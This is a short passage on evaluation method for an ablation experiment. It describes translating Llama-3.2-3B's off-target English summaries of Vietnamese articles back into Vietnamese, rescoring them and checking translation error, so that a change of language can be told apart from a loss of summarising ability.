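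Translating off-target text into the expected language and scoring it again can separate a change of language from a loss of ability. For example, if Llama-3.2-3B summarises Vietnamese articles in English after the ablation, an experimenter can translate those summaries into Vietnamese and rescore them. The experimenter should also translate and score English summaries of known quality, to allow for translation errors. If the two sets score about equally well, the disabled heads affected the language of the summaries but not their content.
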